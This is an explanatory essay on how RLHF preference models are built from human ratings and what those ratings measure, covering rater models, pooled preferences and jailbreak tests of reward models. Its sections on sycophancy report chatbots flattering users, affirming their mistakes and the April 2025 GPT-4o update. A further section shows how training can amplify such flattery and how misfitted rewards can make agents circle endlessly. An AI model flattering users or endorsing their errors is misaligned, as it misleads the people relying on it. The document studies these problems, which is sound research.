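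Audits such as those of Facebook and Twitter can't settle whether a company made an honest mistake or a deliberate choice, because both can produce the same feed. How the company acts when its measures conflict is more informative. YouTube accepted a 20% fall in views in 2012, so it was not simply maximising clicks. But it also reported that more people kept coming back in the long run, so the change suited its business. Meta's new survey model is no more informative, because Meta reports that satisfaction and engagement rose together. We would learn more from how a company responds to a change that users say they want but that permanently reduces how much they use the platform.

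The two faults also need different remedies. Better surveys, longer experiments and less weight on impulsive behaviour would help a company that has misread its users. They would do little to change a company that understands its users but earns more when they stay longer than they want to. That company would need a reason to change, such as a legal penalty, staff bonuses that don't depend on engagement, or subscribers who will cancel if the service stops being worth the price.

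## Human ratings used as preferences in training language models

Companies that build chatbots ask people which of two replies is better and train their language models on the answers. These ratings seem to be better evidence of what people want than the clicks used to rank posts, because raters stop to make a judgement. But the raters are often not the chatbot's users, and they answer whatever question the company chose to ask.

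### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The usual procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

1. A language model writes two replies to the same request.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. The developer fits a second model to many such choices. This *preference model*, also known as a reward model, gives every reply a score.
4. The developer trains the language model to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

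Step 3 normally relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If u(a) and u(b) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a rater picks a is

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

This is the softmax formula for two options, with α set to 1. If one reply scores 2.0 and the other 0.9, the probability that a rater picks the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.46), or 75%. A fitting program starts from the raters' actual choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

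Scores of 102.0 and 100.9 would also give 75%, because only the difference between the scores matters. A high score therefore can't show that a reply was good. A rater who dislikes both replies still has to pick one.

The fitted model predicts the probability that someone from the same pool of raters, following the same instructions, would pick one reply over the other. Developers can test this on comparisons they didn't use to fit the model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, fitted a model to comparisons of helpfulness from a public dataset. It gave the higher score to the raters' choice in 72.6% of new cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This result supports a claim about raters, and the model's numerical output adds nothing to that claim, since any model of behaviour can be rewritten as a reward function.

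### What raters compare when they watch a sequence of actions

Researchers also use comparisons to train robots and game-playing programs. Raters compare two short stretches of behaviour, and researchers usually fit the reward function on the assumption that raters favour the stretch with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that raters judge by something other than this total.

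In one example, a vehicle has to reach a goal, each step carries a penalty of 1 unit, and raters see two stretches of two steps each. Suppose the goal is five steps away at the start.

| Stretch | Sum of rewards | Steps still needed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | 7 | 4 |
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 3 | 0 |

Regret is again the reward lost by not acting optimally. The best route from the start has a total reward of −5. After two steps in the wrong direction, the total for the whole trip will be −2 − 7 = −9, so the regret is 4. If raters compare sums of rewards, they should pick each stretch half the time. If they compare regret, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts they will pick the second stretch with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 98%.

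The two accounts can also rank the same two stretches differently. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The summed-reward account ranks the first car higher because only the second has lost any reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game and asked them to compare paths through it. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and programs trained on the regret account tended to play better. But the account assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for a simple game, but much less so for a tax question the rater couldn't answer.

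### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If raters compare regret but the developer assumes they compare summed reward, the fitted numbers approximate each action's advantage, measured here against the best available action, rather than its reward. A best action has an advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative advantage. In the vehicle example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. These numbers stay the same whether reaching the goal is worth 50 units or 5,000, so they don't measure how much anyone wants to reach it.

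Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, analysed what happens when a developer uses these advantages as rewards anyway. If the advantages are exact, the mistake is another case of reward shaping and does little harm. The best action always has an advantage of 0 and no action has more, so a program that maximises the total still picks the best action every time. It may even learn faster, because each advantage already takes the future into account.

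Fitted advantages are seldom exact, however, and comparisons between stretches of equal length don't determine their overall level. Suppose the fitting adds 1.5 to every step. Both stretches gain 3 units, so the predicted choices don't change. But a step away from the goal is now worth −0.5 and a step back is worth 1.5. The vehicle gains 1 unit each time it goes back and forth, so a program that maximises total reward will never reach the goal. If the fitting instead subtracts a constant from every step, the program may end a task that it ought to continue.

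Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations with artificial raters who compared regret. Treating the advantage as a reward performed differently from taking the action with the highest advantage in only 75 of them. In 73 of those, which method did better depended, as they had predicted, on whether going round in circles earned or lost reward. They could reduce the problem by including stretches that continue past the end of the task, when nothing more happens and the reward is 0. This pushes the highest advantage in each situation towards 0.

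Language-model training mostly avoids the problem because developers treat each reply as a separate decision, so the same reply scores highest whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The difference would matter if a developer added up scores over a whole conversation. The chatbot could then raise its total by prolonging the conversation if a typical reply scored +1, or by cutting it short if a typical reply scored −1. Comparisons between single replies can't show which typical score is right.

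### Getting raters to fit the formula

A developer can try to make raters do what the formula assumes, instead of looking for a better account of what they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Every participant first learned the scoring rules, so the researchers knew the reward function they were trying to recover.

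| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's sum of rewards or regret | 39–43 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained raters to calculate one of them | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained raters in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

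In the last row, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage raters to compare sums, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage them to compare regret. In another experiment, which involved chance, a question meant to move raters towards a third account moved them significantly towards regret instead.

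The groups were small, but the results bear on what a rating measures, because a few words in the question changed some of the answers even though everyone had the same scoring rules. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore compare ratings to survey responses. They also cite evidence that raters sometimes override their own judgement when they think they are teaching a system how to behave.

More accurate predictions of raters' choices didn't always mean a better inferred reward function either. Training raters to compare sums of rewards made the summed-reward formula predict their choices more accurately, but the reward functions fitted to those choices did comparatively poorly in the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this happened because sums of rewards may not be enough to identify the reward function.

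### Pooling raters who want different things

Preference models usually combine the choices of many raters without recording who made which choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a company whose chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students.

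Suppose 80% of students have high incomes and value other content 1 unit more than information about the grant. The remaining 20% have low incomes and value the grant information 10 units more. If everyone picks what they value more, other content wins 80% of comparisons, and the preference model scores it log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39 units, higher. But the grant information is worth more on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. The comparisons would be the same if low-income students valued it 1,000 units more than other content.

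Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. They also show that the usual method ranks replies correctly by average value when, roughly, raters' disagreements follow the same pattern for every reply. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because a minority cares about the grant far more than anyone cares about the alternative.

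With more than two options, the fitted scores need not follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank options by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each option wins. Suppose raters compare a short answer, a detailed one and a rambling one. Sixty percent like brevity and rank them in that order. The other 40% want as much information as possible, and rank the detailed answer first, the rambling one second and the short one last. The detailed answer then scores highest, winning an average of 70% of its comparisons to the short answer's 60%, even though most raters prefer the short one.

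| Answer | Wins against the short answer | Wins against the detailed answer | Wins against the rambling answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The detailed answer gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the short one. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted formula predicts that 58% of them would pick the detailed answer over the short one, but only 40% do. The preference model therefore mispredicts even the raters' behaviour. Without the rambling answer, the short one would have scored highest, so the developer's choice of which answers to compare affects what the raters appear to want.

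Raters may also differ because the developer gave them different instructions. In the public dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, some raters picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The researchers tested preference models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model fitted only to the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases. The rate was 25.1% for a model fitted to both sets of ratings and 3.7% for one fitted only to the harmlessness ratings, but the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

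Siththaranjan and colleagues then fitted a model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data affected the ratings. When they judged each reply by the bottom of its range, the model favoured the harmful answer in only 13.4% of cases. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. This method helps when nobody recorded the raters' instructions. A developer that did record them can fit separate models for helpfulness and harm and decide openly how to weigh the two.

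### Whether raters reward flattery

A rater may also pick a reply because it is pleasant to read. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes, and many researchers have suspected that ratings encourage it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was among the best predictors of which reply raters picked, although raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

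*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 chatbots affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They may have wanted to hear that they were right, but their ratings don't show whether they would still want that after some thought.

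The most careful check on the raters weakens the explanation that they simply like agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far replies in three public datasets agreed with the user. When two replies differed in how far they agreed, raters picked the one that agreed more about 59% of the time in two of the datasets and 52% in the third. The effect was often largest where the user was right, which is when a chatbot ought to agree.

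Raters sometimes preferred the more agreeable reply even when the user was wrong, but the datasets differed. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply's win rate was 23.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies. In Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries to study diverse values, it lost slightly more often than it won. The results seem to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

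### How training amplifies a slight bias

Even a slight bias among raters can have a large effect, because step 4 pushes the language model towards whatever scores well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this using the standard result for training with a penalty on change:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

Here k sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a user has made a mistake, and the language model initially agrees with it 30% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing reply to a correction 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the agreeing reply a score log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20 units, higher. With k at 10, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(2.0), or about 7.4, so the model now agrees 76% of the time, even though the raters were nearly evenly divided. If it had initially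 agreed only 1% of the time, it would now agree just 7% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often scores favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available preference models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less often on the rest.

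Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest correction that would prevent training from increasing agreement with mistakes. In the example above, the developer would subtract 0.20 from the score of every agreeing reply, which would bring the rate back to 30%. The developer has to know that the user is mistaken and that the reply agrees with the mistake. The ratings don't include either fact, so the correction requires a separate judgement.

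### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

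OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT as a further source of reward. These ratings have an advantage over hired raters' judgments because they come from the people whose wants are in question. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment and did not report how the model behaved without the user ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

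OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The model did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so a model trained to earn them was likely to pass. Because the trial measured whether people approved of the replies, it was a poor test of whether approval was a good guide to what they wanted.

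In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' responses looked good, so a prediction that users will approve would no longer be enough to release a model.

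### Judges, profiles and better samples of raters

Research in 2026 suggests that fixing the human ratings would not be enough. Developers can replace the raters with a language model that judges replies against written criteria, but those criteria can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its criteria for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

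For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small language model on criteria that emphasised the value, and again on criteria that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first case and 36.9% in the second, a small gap that appeared for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, so the result shows that emphasising a value can do so but not how common this is.

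Information about the user had a larger effect. Putting a short profile of an invented user directly before that user's message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile meant to help a chatbot serve someone's preferences can therefore make it more likely to endorse their mistakes.

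Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. Developers can evidently build chatbots that rarely agree inappropriately, at least on this test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters, a better balance between cases that call for agreement and those that call for correction, and leaving profiles out when a task requires the chatbot to disagree.

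Shapira and colleagues also suggest having someone other than the person who wrote a request rate the replies. They suspect that sycophancy is worse when the same person does both, because that person may share the mistake in the reply. If they are right, developers have to choose between an independent rater, who is more likely to notice the user's error, and the user, who knows more about what they wanted.

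### Whether to call it a preference at all

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop treating preferences as what AI systems ought to satisfy. Raters typically answer a narrow question, such as how well a reply follows instructions, so they are judging whether the reply is good of its kind. A person can judge that an essay is a good answer to an exam question without wanting to read it, and a well-written reply may be useless to the person who asked for it.

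They also object that people's preferences change as they learn, depend on the people around them, and may be incomplete when values conflict. A developer could handle some of this by estimating considered preferences. That doesn't help when a person's values change, because neither the old values nor the new ones are necessarily better informed. A chatbot that can influence the change, like the pantry that advertised crisps, may also have an incentive to manipulate people.

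Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role, such as what a good assistant would do, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. The GPT-4o case gives this some support, because users' approval favoured the update while OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. But somebody still has to judge whether a reply meets a standard, and a developer who collects such judgements at scale will probably fit a model to them. That model would have the same difficulties with pooled raters and leading questions, but it would at least be labelled accurately, as a model of judgements about a standard rather than of what a user wants.

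Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept the current method for limited tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking mathematics homework, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality or time against comfort.

A developer might reply that "preference model" is harmless shorthand, because engineers know that the scores predict ratings and test them accordingly, and the chatbots are useful. Knox and colleagues give this reply some support, since they found that mistaking an advantage for a reward usually did little damage. In some technical work, though, "preference" has little to do with what anyone wants. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) builds "preference pairs" from two outputs of the same language model, one from before it was trained to be less toxic and one from after, and counts the later output as preferred without anyone comparing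 the two. Readers are unlikely to be misled, because the paper explains where the pairs come from.

The reply is sound as long as the developer claims only to predict ratings and tests that claim on the kind of responses it will use the model to score. Training makes this harder because it selects for responses that the preference model scores highly, and these will differ from the ones raters originally saw. Some will score highly only because the preference model is wrong about them. The developer therefore needs ratings of the new responses, even if the model predicts raters' original choices well.

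The shorthand becomes harmful when the company tells users that the chatbot gives them what they want. New ratings can't support that claim if users approve of flattery in the moment and regret it later. The company would have to wait until some users who asked for advice had acted on it or learned that it was wrong, and then ask them which reply they wished they had received.
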